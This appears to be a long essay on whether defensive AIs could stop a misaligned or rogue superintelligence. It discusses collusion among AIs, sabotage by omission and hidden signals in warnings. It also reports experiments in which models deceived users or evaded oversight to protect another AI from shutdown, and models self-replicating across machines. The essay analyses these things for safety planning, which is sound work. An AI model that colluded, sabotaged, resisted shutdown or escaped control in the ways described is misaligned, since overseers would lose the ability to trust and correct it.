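Kokotajlo objects that nobody in *AI 2027* could supply a good enough adviser, because OpenBrain has no trustworthy rival of similar ability. The Chinese company DeepCent may have a capable enough AI, but he says American leaders neither would nor should trust an adviser from it. He challenges Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicts that Buterin will get stuck on who builds the advisers, because nobody can do it before 2028 and by then OpenBrain and its AI may be undermining anyone who tries. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that it may matter more whether people can work out by 2028 how to tell if an AI is aligned.

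The real world of late 2026 looks better than the story in one respect, because several companies have public models of similar ability. That doesn't make any of those models trustworthy, and no experiment has tested a monitor against a persuader far more capable than itself. So Kokotajlo's objection is strong against a plan that relies on one AI to detect another's deception, but weaker against protections that don't need a clever adviser, such as short messages, waiting periods and several signatures. Officials must still be willing to apply those rules to the AI they rely on most. In the race ending, they trust Agent-5 too much by 2028 to want the rules, so they would need to adopt them before they trusted any AI that much.

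## Would the defending AIs stay on the defenders' side?

Rules can limit the harm from an AI that officials trust too much, but defenders still need AIs to monitor networks, write fixes and give advice. Even if nobody has hacked it, a hospital's defensive AI could share the attacker's misaligned goals, quietly do poor work, or make a deal with the attacker because both would gain.

### Would more companies mean safer AI?

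Demski, replying under Kokotajlo's post, doubts that having many leading AI companies would add much safety. Even with hundreds or thousands of them, he argues, they would all train AI with similar methods and data, so their AIs could have the same faults. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) supports part of his argument, noting that the theoretical causes of misalignment, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour during training, aren't specific to any one developer's methods.

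If misalignment has a common cause, all the companies are much more likely to produce misaligned AI. Suppose each of ten companies has a 50% chance of doing so. If those chances are independent, all ten fail about once in a thousand times. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the standard methods produce misaligned AI whoever uses them, and that otherwise each company independently has a 29% chance of failing. Each company's overall chance of failing is still about 50%, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 30%, and adding more companies wouldn't bring it below 30%.

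Models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In a set of 349 models, having the same developer raised this agreement by only about seven percentage points, so using models from different developers removes little of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for averaging monitors' readings, any number of models that similar would be equivalent to fewer than 1.3 independent ones.

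Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a second supplier helps so little. If two AIs wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In tests of 15 open-weight models, the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model were wrong 15% of the time, using models from different families would cut joint mistakes from 6.8% to 5.6%, while halving both error rates within the same family would cut them to 3.1%. The measured rate of joint mistakes was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Under another method of reading the models' internal activity, it was slightly higher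 for different-family pairs. A hospital choosing a second AI to check its first should therefore care more about the second AI's accuracy than about who made it.

Using several AIs does help against honest mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 AI-written programs, all built to the same specification, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. The gain was smaller in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), where voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that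 independent failures would have allowed.

Some claims that AI models are alike go further than the evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different developers' models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed the original paper's main similarity threshold. The original paper's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alike models seem depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. For example, if a question has one very tempting wrong answer, even unrelated models will often choose it.

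Models can also make the same mistakes without having the same goals, and their behaviour varies more than their errors would suggest. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios, measuring honesty, acceptance of oversight and similar qualities under pressure. Pass rates ranged from 43% to 90%. Anthropic's three models all passed about 80% or more, and Mistral's three all passed less than half, so a developer's choices seem to matter a lot. This variation is some evidence against Demski's view, though passing such tests doesn't prove that a model has good goals. All the model families were also weak at resisting deliberate manipulation, which an attacker would try on the defenders' AIs.

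Demski adds that contaminated training data can make one AI act like another. Researchers have shown a version of this called subliminal learning. They give one model a trait, such as a love of cats, then train a second model on its answers about unrelated subjects. The second model picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) says this works mainly when both models started as the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which a trait passed between different models when the questions covered a broad enough range. The danger is therefore greatest for defenders who all adapt the same open-weight model, as small hospitals and utilities might.

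Misaligned AIs may not have a steady goal to share. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that the longer frontier models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures came from inconsistency rather than a consistent tendency towards the wrong result. If that remains true of much stronger systems, defensive AIs are less likely to be secretly working towards the attacker's goals, but they would also be less reliable defenders.

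### What would an omission prove?

An AI with bad goals can also harm its owners by neglecting the defences that would stop it, or by building them badly. Davidson thinks this would be risky for the AI. His test, which compares the AI's ideas for defence with those of human experts, might expose an omission, and people might then train away the misalignment behind it. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. He expects that some employees would decide the AI was evil, but too few to get anything done.

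A numerical example shows why Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance of sabotage. They also think a saboteur would leave out a given great idea 60% of the time, and a loyal AI 30% of the time. One omission raises their suspicion to 18%, and five independent omissions raise it to 78%. But a colleague who thinks a loyal AI would also leave out such ideas 60% of the time should still be at 10% after all five. So Davidson is right that omissions are evidence, and Kokotajlo is right that sensible people could disagree about what the same list proves. They could reduce the disagreement by running the test many times on older, weaker models that they have better reason to trust, to learn how often a loyal AI misses good ideas.

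*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated safety research is likely to contain systematic errors that human reviewers won't catch, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI on human approval, which rewards work that looks correct. Sabotage would therefore be hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes.

Davidson's test also covers only ideas that the experts thought of. If the company trains the AI to stop leaving these ideas out, the AI may learn to leave out only ideas that no expert would think of. Comparing lists from several companies' AIs would help, since one AI might mention what another had concealed. But Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges gives only about as much information as two independent votes.

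They also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The defenders ask two AIs whether a fix closes a security hole, and separately whether it leaves the hole open. If both AIs say yes to both questions, they have made at least one mistake in common. This catches careless AIs but not consistent liars, because an AI that says a bad fix closes the hole and denies that it leaves the hole open doesn't contradict itself.

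It is safer to give an untrusted AI work whose results people can test. Engineers can measure how fast an air filter cleans a room, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof. People can't test a national defence strategy in the same way, and an AI could do far more harm by leaving something out of it.

### Would the AIs side with each other or with people?

Misaligned AIs could work together even if they wanted different things. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. This would be an extreme case of collusion, meaning secret cooperation among AI systems against the people they work for.

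Davidson asks why the AIs would make a deal with each other rather than with a group of people. A single AI that sided with people could expose all the others. People can also back their promises with legal institutions they intend to uphold, while AIs plotting to lie and break the law have little reason to trust each other. He compares the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win. GideonF, another commenter, imagines three misaligned AIs that would each get a third of the future by conspiring. One of them might do better by helping people defeat the other two in exchange for 80%.

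Let *c* be the chance that the conspiracy succeeds and *s* the share an AI would then get. Let *k* be the chance that people keep their promise and *h* the share they offer. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and gets nothing when a conspiracy fails or a promise is broken, informing on the others pays when

*kh* > *cs*.

With a 90% chance of success and three equal shares, the right-hand side is 0.3. GideonF's offer of 80% therefore works if the AI sees more than a 37.5% chance that people will keep their promise, and an offer of 1% can't work. However, Davidson points out that some AIs may gain little from having more once they have a certain amount. If 1% is all an AI can use, it gains as much from 1% as from a third of everything. An offer of just 1% could then work, and the AI should inform whenever people are more likely to keep their promise than the conspiracy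 is to succeed (*k* > *c*).

Finnveden favours trying to make deals with AIs, but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if offering AIs a large share of future resources would prevent one, he thinks people probably wouldn't make the offer. He also expects the AIs to ensure that each keeps some bargaining power afterwards, so they would have less need for promises to each other. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not. He adds that a few people could fund a payment without all of humanity agreeing to it.

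They also disagree about whether people could work out which AI was telling the truth. Finnveden thinks that beyond some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge AIs' competing accusations. Davidson's defector would then be much less useful, because people might not believe it. If 20 AIs have to keep a secret and each has an independent 10% chance of informing, the secret survives only 12% of the time. If people believe an informer only one time in five, it survives 67% of the time. If the 20 are copies of one model that all make the same choice, it survives 90% of the time even if people believe every informer.

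Ruthenis rejects any deal between a superintelligence and people as they are now. He argues that people couldn't verify that it would comply or force it to, so it would betray them once they stopped being useful. Laws make people's promises more believable to the AI but don't solve this problem, because they give people no more reason to believe the AI's promises. A deal avoids his objection only if people get what they were promised before the AI could benefit from betraying them.

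### Making collusion harder

Drexler, who proposed the active shield in 1986, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. Collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, and interact repeatedly, and when the plot can survive some defections. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. For example, they can have several different AIs propose answers and others look for faults in those answers, limit communication between the AIs, and give each one only the information it needs.

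His argument is persuasive for AIs that answer questions inside a system that people control. It is much less persuasive for a mutual defence network, whose members have to exchange warnings and fixes quickly for years and all know who the other members are. The channel that lets a bank's AI warn a hospital's AI could also let them plot together. Members could restrict messages to a fixed format and keep records that people can read, though a superintelligence might still hide signals in ordinary warnings.

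The attacker may not need to bargain with the whole network. To black out one city, it needs a bargain only with the AI that runs that city's grid. The protection Drexler expects from large numbers of AIs then disappears, unless other members' AIs can see what the grid's AI is doing and stop it.

### Experiments on AI alliances

Researchers have started to study cooperation among current models, though nobody can test whether superintelligences would collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used two four-player games, a card game of bluffing and a game about gathering apples and cleaning a shared river. They offered an AI player either a secret channel to one partner or secret hints for the two of them, and told it explicitly that this would be unfair to the others. Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the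 time.

The two exceptions, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Claude had also refused openly available tools that were fair to everyone, so its earlier refusals may have had little to do with fairness. An attacker is unlikely to describe its offer as unfair, so the neutral version better indicates how a defensive AI might respond.

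One refusal could still prevent an alliance. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, so only 3% of its attempted alliances formed. This somewhat supports Drexler's case for using different AIs. The experiment is weaker evidence about Davidson's defector, because the players could accept or refuse an offer but not report it. Without the instruction to win, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though the eight open-weight models behaved as before.

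*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is more worrying for Davidson. Eight recent models from American and Chinese developers each learned about past dealings with another AI. Without being asked to protect it, all eight acted in some cases to save the other AI from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%, by deceiving their users or evading oversight. They did this even for AIs they recognised as uncooperative. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the models learned of the relationship from documents they read during their task (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

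The protected AI had offered nothing in return, which suggests that some models may be reluctant to expose another AI even when they gain nothing from silence. That would lower the chance of a defector. But 99% is the highest rate, not the average, and the experiments didn't offer the models a reward for informing. A useful next test would combine the two designs by having an AI discover a plot, offering it a credible reward for reporting it, and letting the plotters make a rival offer. *Colosseum* (2026) provides part of the method by giving cooperating agents a secret channel and checking both their messages and their actions for collusion.

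### Paying weaker AIs to inform

Ruthenis's objection concerns a superintelligence, but the defenders' own AIs are weaker, and people may be able to bargain with them. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over themselves, in which people would compensate them for helping to prevent takeovers by later AIs. Such an AI may have no better option, since the later AIs probably won't share its goals either. A commenter on the proposal suggests making the AIs' goals more likely to differ by changing the training data, and its order, between generations.

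*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a deal that would help detect sabotage. People could promise some resources to a misaligned AI that is no longer in use if it points out where its copies secretly colluded to sabotage safety research. They could check that evidence immediately, whereas they might not find out for years whether an AI had kept a promise to stay out of a takeover. The post therefore recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete soon, which also avoids much of Ruthenis's objection.

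The AI has to believe the offer too. Finnveden writes in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that AIs are poorly placed to judge promises, because people control so much of what they see. A company that tests its models with fake offers will make its real offers harder to believe. The company may also lack the authority to promise what an AI wants, such as legal rights or a share of resources far in the future. And if progress is fast, there may be little time to make a deal after AIs become strong enough for people to need one and before they become too strong to accept it.

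An attacker can make offers as well. It might promise the hospital's AI more computing power, or protection from being replaced, in exchange for ignoring one intrusion. The hospital has an advantage if it can provide what it offers now, while the attacker can do so only after it wins. The hospital loses that advantage if the attacker already controls enough money or computers to provide what it offers immediately.

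### One trustworthy defender, and how to recognise it

Kokotajlo says that several companies close to the frontier aren't enough, because at least one must have aligned AIs. He thinks that is unlikely while companies are racing. If no company has aligned AIs, better monitoring and faster patches won't make the proposal work, because the AIs doing the monitoring and patching may be serving the attacker or themselves.

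For some tasks, people wouldn't need to know which AI to trust. If only one AI in five is honest and it finds a flaw in the grid's software, it can show engineers how to reproduce the flaw, and they can confirm it themselves. They only need to make sure the other four can't stop it from reporting what it found. But if the question is whether the grid's own AI is plotting something, and the evidence is too complicated for people to follow, they have only the honest AI's word against that of the other four.

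To pick out the one honest AI among five, people need a test that untrustworthy AIs usually fail. Suppose the honest AI passes 90% of the time and each of the other four passes 30% of the time. An AI that passes one test then has a 43% chance of being the honest one, and an AI that passes three independent tests has an 87% chance. But if the other four recognise the tests and behave well during them, they also pass 90% of the time, and the chance stays at 20% however many tests people run.

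The proposal therefore needs a defender capable enough to be useful against the attacker but not so capable that it can fake good behaviour in every test people can devise. Petrova and Burden found that models which did well on one kind of good behaviour tended to do well on others, which should make today's models easier to test. Nobody knows whether this pattern will hold for an AI strong enough to delay a superintelligence.

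## Could defenders hunt down or cut off an AI that has spread?

If people can't tell which AIs to trust, they may find out only when one escapes and copies itself onto computers around the world. It would then be a rogue AI, one that no person or organisation controls. Defenders would have to choose between protecting its targets and pursuing its copies.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down a hostile AI, because a powerful AI could capture whatever apparatus ran the hunt. He has in mind the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology could let a few people devastate civilisation. People who discuss it often assume that the only answer is a dominant power that watches everybody, but Buterin thinks this can't work in a world of rival states.

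Kokotajlo replies that armour isn't always practical, which is why societies catch murderers. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are always aligned. He says it may be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

The comparison with murder fits those weaker AIs best. Police usually outnumber a murderer, who has only one body. A superintelligence that has spread may have a million copies and outthink everyone looking for it.

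A hunt also threatens the attacker's survival, which gives it reason to attack at much worse odds, as in the earlier deterrence example. Defenders who start a hunt that they can't finish quickly may therefore provoke an attack. Armour, by contrast, helps to deter an attack by lowering its chance of success.

Nobody has yet had to hunt down a superintelligence. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that AIs have already broken out of their own systems and into other people's, but that full escape remains hypothetical. The abilities needed for full escape are appearing, though. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which a fairly small open-weight model copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents. Anthropic warned in October that an AI spread across many hijacked devices would have no central point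 to shut off, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). One expert saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the warning.

### Starving the rogue of computing power

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at options that might reach the whole world and that one country might carry out alone at short notice: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown, and nuclear detonations high above the Earth to destroy electronics. He leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

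The first of Vermeer's AI tools is "digital vermin", programs that spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. He compares them to a pest deliberately released into an ecosystem. He credits the idea to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, whose original version described an accident in which digital organisms "went feral" and jumped from simulations into real computers.

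Vermin would have to be able to break into computers and stay there, and to modify themselves well enough to spread to new kinds of computer and compete with the rogue. Vermeer thinks the first ability is a reasonable assumption, because the rogue would presumably already have it. He is unsure about the second, since an intelligent enough rogue might adapt faster than the vermin and wipe them out.

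The first assumption looks doubtful too. A rogue with superhuman hacking skills would show that such skills are possible, but the defenders' AI may be months behind. Vermeer also has to assume that the rogue hasn't secured its computers against the vermin. But a superintelligence could repair the flaw that let it into a server and so shut everyone else out.

If Buterin is right that secure software will eventually favour defence, it will favour whoever controls a machine, including a rogue AI that has taken one over. Defenders would have to break into that machine to remove the AI. Better software security would therefore help defenders protect their own machines but make it harder to hunt down an AI that has already spread.

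If the vermin did work, they could delay the rogue considerably. If they took nine-tenths of its computing power, a month's work would take it ten months, provided that computing power was the limit. But much of that power would come from other people's machines. A hospital can't use its servers while they are busy with pointless calculations, whichever program is responsible.

People would also have to get rid of the vermin afterwards. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch, but he treats it as optional, because stopping the rogue might matter more than recovery and because the rogue could find the switch and use it. Self-modification also makes the switch less reliable. If there are a billion copies and one in a million has lost the switch, pressing it leaves 1,000 vermin, which will produce the next generation.

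### Hunter/killer AI

Vermeer's second tool, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI on every system it had infected and delete it. The hunter/killer AI would need to break into those systems, defeat an opponent that adapts and has plenty of computing power, and stay under human control or be aligned with people.

He suspects that nobody can build a hunter that meets both of the last two requirements. A hunter with less independence than the rogue may lose to it. People could have another AI supervise the hunter, but that supervision might also make it too weak to win. If the hunter has to ask a person before it deletes anything from a hospital's server, the rogue can move while the person is reading the request. Without that check, one mistake repeated on thousands of servers could destroy patients' records across a country.

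The hunters would have to be fast, as a simple model shows. Let *g* be the factor by which the number of rogue copies would grow in a day, and *h* the share that the hunters remove each day. The number of copies falls only if

*g* × (1 − *h*) < 1.

If the number of rogue copies doubles every day, defenders must remove more than half of them daily to shrink it. Removing 60% a day would eliminate a million copies in about two months, but at 40% the number would still grow by 20% a day. Stopping the hunt early achieves little, because 1,000 remaining copies can grow back to a million in ten days.

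Removing a rogue AI therefore helps much more when somebody also fixes the vulnerability it used to get in, because that lowers *g*. A mutual defence network could share those fixes even if it never hunted for rogue AIs.

Vermeer sees computing power as one big advantage for the hunters. They could have whole data centres to themselves, while the rogue might have to gather computing power from many scattered devices and overcome those devices' defences. If ability depends closely on computing power, he thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunters under control.

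Whether a rogue AI is short of computing power depends on how it got loose. One that has just escaped from its developer, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's second scenario, could well be. Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* has plenty, because it runs the data centres with the approval of both governments. That approval also means nobody would be left to hunt it down.

Hunters could also go rogue. They would need to break into computers, copy themselves and resist removal, which are the same skills that made the first rogue dangerous. A misaligned hunter might be in a better position than its target, because officials would have told everybody to let it in. It could delete most of the rogue's copies, spare a few to prolong the emergency, and keep its powers. A hospital's own defensive AI would also have trouble telling a hunter from an intruder. Hunters could carry a digital signature, but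 intruders would then have a strong reason to steal it.

### Cutting off the internet, or the electricity

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers doing this by disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or cutting physical connections.

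Routing is hard to stop because many of the companies that control it are outside the United States. A capable AI could manage without the directory by storing the numeric addresses that people can't remember. The directory does look easier to shut down than routing, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. The physical connections include more than 1,500 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect them all fast enough, although damaging the main ones would slow traffic a lot.

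Any of these measures would at best stop the rogue AI from spreading, and people would then have to remove it without the internet. A shutdown would also block the warnings and fixes that mutual defence depends on, unless the members had already set up another channel.

The nuclear option relies on a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which could harm people more than it harms the AI. Other nuclear states might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option is viable.

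Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the later steps can undermine the AI tools. A shutdown would cut off the internet they need to reach the rogue AI's copies, and a pulse could destroy the data centres that give them their advantage.

He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He considers AI tools more promising, but highly speculative. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all preventing one.

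That pessimism applies to defenders who start after the AI has spread widely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward while it is confined to data centres, and much more difficult once it has reached personal computers. A rogue AI that starts at one site and doubles daily occupies about 1,000 sites after ten days and a million after twenty. Cutting the power to one building on the first day could achieve more than everything on Vermeer's list on the twentieth. But defenders would have to notice the escape that day and know which building to cut off, and the same paper warns that tracking down a rogue AI could be effectively impossible.

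### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials might not know they were facing an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in total. Seven were current or former heads or senior leaders of American government bodies, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group played the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

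In the first turn, they heard that a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody understood why.

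During the first turn, the participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| Rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

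The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Let *p* be the chance that China was responsible, with a rogue AI as the only other suspect. Let *x* be the harm from mobilising against China when the AI did it, and *y* the harm from cooperating with China when China did it. Mobilising is the better choice only if

*p* > *x* / (*x* + *y*).

If mobilising when China was not responsible would be three times as bad as failing to mobilise when it was, officials should be more than 75% sure that China was responsible before they mobilise. A superintelligent attacker would have a strong reason to plant evidence that made them that sure, because it might not have to fight the two countries best able to stop it if it could get them to fight each other.

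The participants also looked for responses that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This is a good argument for protective defence, because a backup water pump helps whether the attacker is China, terrorists or a rogue AI, while a hunter/killer AI is useful only if defenders know what to hunt.

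In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants said an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. All the groups wanted to work with China and to have a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up in advance. They also doubted that the government could switch off all the vulnerable machines, since many companies make them, some of them abroad. Some suggested building physical off-switches into the machines.

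Two groups argued about what to ask of the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The exercise is evidence about how officials reason, but it can't show whether their plans would work. The second turn may also have been easier than reality, because Smith and colleagues told the players that an AI was responsible. A real government might still be arguing about that a week or a month later. RAND Europe has since run exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

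### Whose computers may defenders enter?

A government that knew it was hunting an AI would still need the right to enter the computers where the AI was running. A company that sends a defensive AI into someone else's server may be breaking the law, even if it only wants to remove an intruder. The rogue AI can use any server it breaks into, spend stolen money and deceive people into helping it.

Defenders can enter a computer that the rogue AI is running on if the owner gives permission. Otherwise, perhaps only the police or another state body could act, and then only if the rogue was breaking the law and the computer was within their jurisdiction. A government could take over a company's defensive AI and give it wider powers, but those powers would still apply only within that country. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that once agents can copy themselves, obtain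 computing power and evade shutdown across many organisations, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

These limits could decide whether a hunt succeeds. Hunters who remove 60% of the copies each day from a rogue that doubles daily shrink the total by 20% a day. If they may enter only half of the infected computers, they remove 30% of all copies, and the total at first grows by 40% a day. They would need access to more than five-sixths of the infected computers to shrink the total at all. The rogue would also move to countries that kept the hunters out.

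Working within the law has advantages too. Defenders can openly raise money, hire staff, use official communications and ask the authorities for help, and people have more reason to believe them. Most importantly, they often don't have to break in. If a cloud company agrees that one of its customers is a rogue AI, its staff can close the account or unplug the machine, however well the AI has secured its software. Legal access can therefore solve the problem that made vermin and hunters look weak.

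Getting a court order might also take a week, during which a rogue AI that doubles daily would grow 128-fold. Members of a mutual defence network could avoid that delay by agreeing beforehand to let each other isolate infected computers. But if members can enter each other's systems, an attacker that captures one defensive AI can reach them all. It would be safer to let members only disconnect a machine, not read or delete anything on it, and to make the permission expire after a few hours.

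Prior agreement doesn't help if the attacker stays within the law. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains much of its power by giving advice that officials choose to follow, and giving persuasive advice isn't a crime. An AI's owner may also want it to take over, and would then never agree to let defenders in. Governments could pass laws that let defensive AIs act earlier and on weaker evidence, but these would expose ordinary people to intrusive searches by machines. And if a powerful defensive AI broke the law, the public might react so fiercely that the AI could continue its work only by seizing power itself.

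### Does complete defence turn into control?

Some critics of defensive AI think it would end up in control anyway. An AI that guards a house has to guard more than the front door, because an attacker could cut off the electricity or destroy the AI's computer from a distance. So it has to guard the power station, then the station's suppliers, and then everything that could threaten them. To stop every threat, it would have to watch and control much of the world.

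Reserves can interrupt that chain for a while. A hospital with its own generator and a week's fuel doesn't have to control the grid that week, and one with paper copies of its most important records can treat patients without its network. Separate owners can also divide the work, so that the grid operator guards the grid and the hospital guards itself, without either needing power over the other. They can hold off an attacker until the fuel runs out, but they can't promise to stop every threat for ever.

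A promise to find every copy of a rogue AI is another matter. If a thousand copies are scattered at random and the authorities watch a share *c* of the computers that could run them, the chance that every copy is on a watched computer is

*c*¹⁰⁰⁰.

Watching 99% of the computers gives about a 1 in 23,000 chance of complete eradication. To raise that chance to 90%, the authorities would have to watch about 99.99% of them. A clever rogue would also look for the unwatched ones. Complete eradication therefore requires something close to the universal surveillance that Buterin fears. If a rogue captured the surveillance system, it would have access to nearly every computer in the world.

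Kokotajlo hopes to avoid this with international control over the development of advanced AI. He accepts that this would concentrate power, but only in roughly the way the United Nations Security Council does, and he thinks it could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. In a reply to his post, Noah Weinberger points out that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. A veto would make it harder for an AI to use the controlling body against everyone else, but it would also let one captured or stubborn government block action against a rogue AI.

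Defenders can also narrow what they monitor. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that in the long run, preventing harm depends less on controlling AI models than on controlling what else is needed to cause harm. Checks on companies that make DNA to order, for example, don't require anyone to inspect private laptops.

Monitoring only large data centres could also help defenders find a rogue AI. If a superintelligence needs a large data centre's computing power to work at full strength, inspectors could watch a few thousand buildings and ignore personal computers. A rogue AI would then have to choose between staying powerful where people could find it and hiding on small machines where it was slower or less capable. The more efficient AI becomes, the less speed or capability it would lose by hiding.
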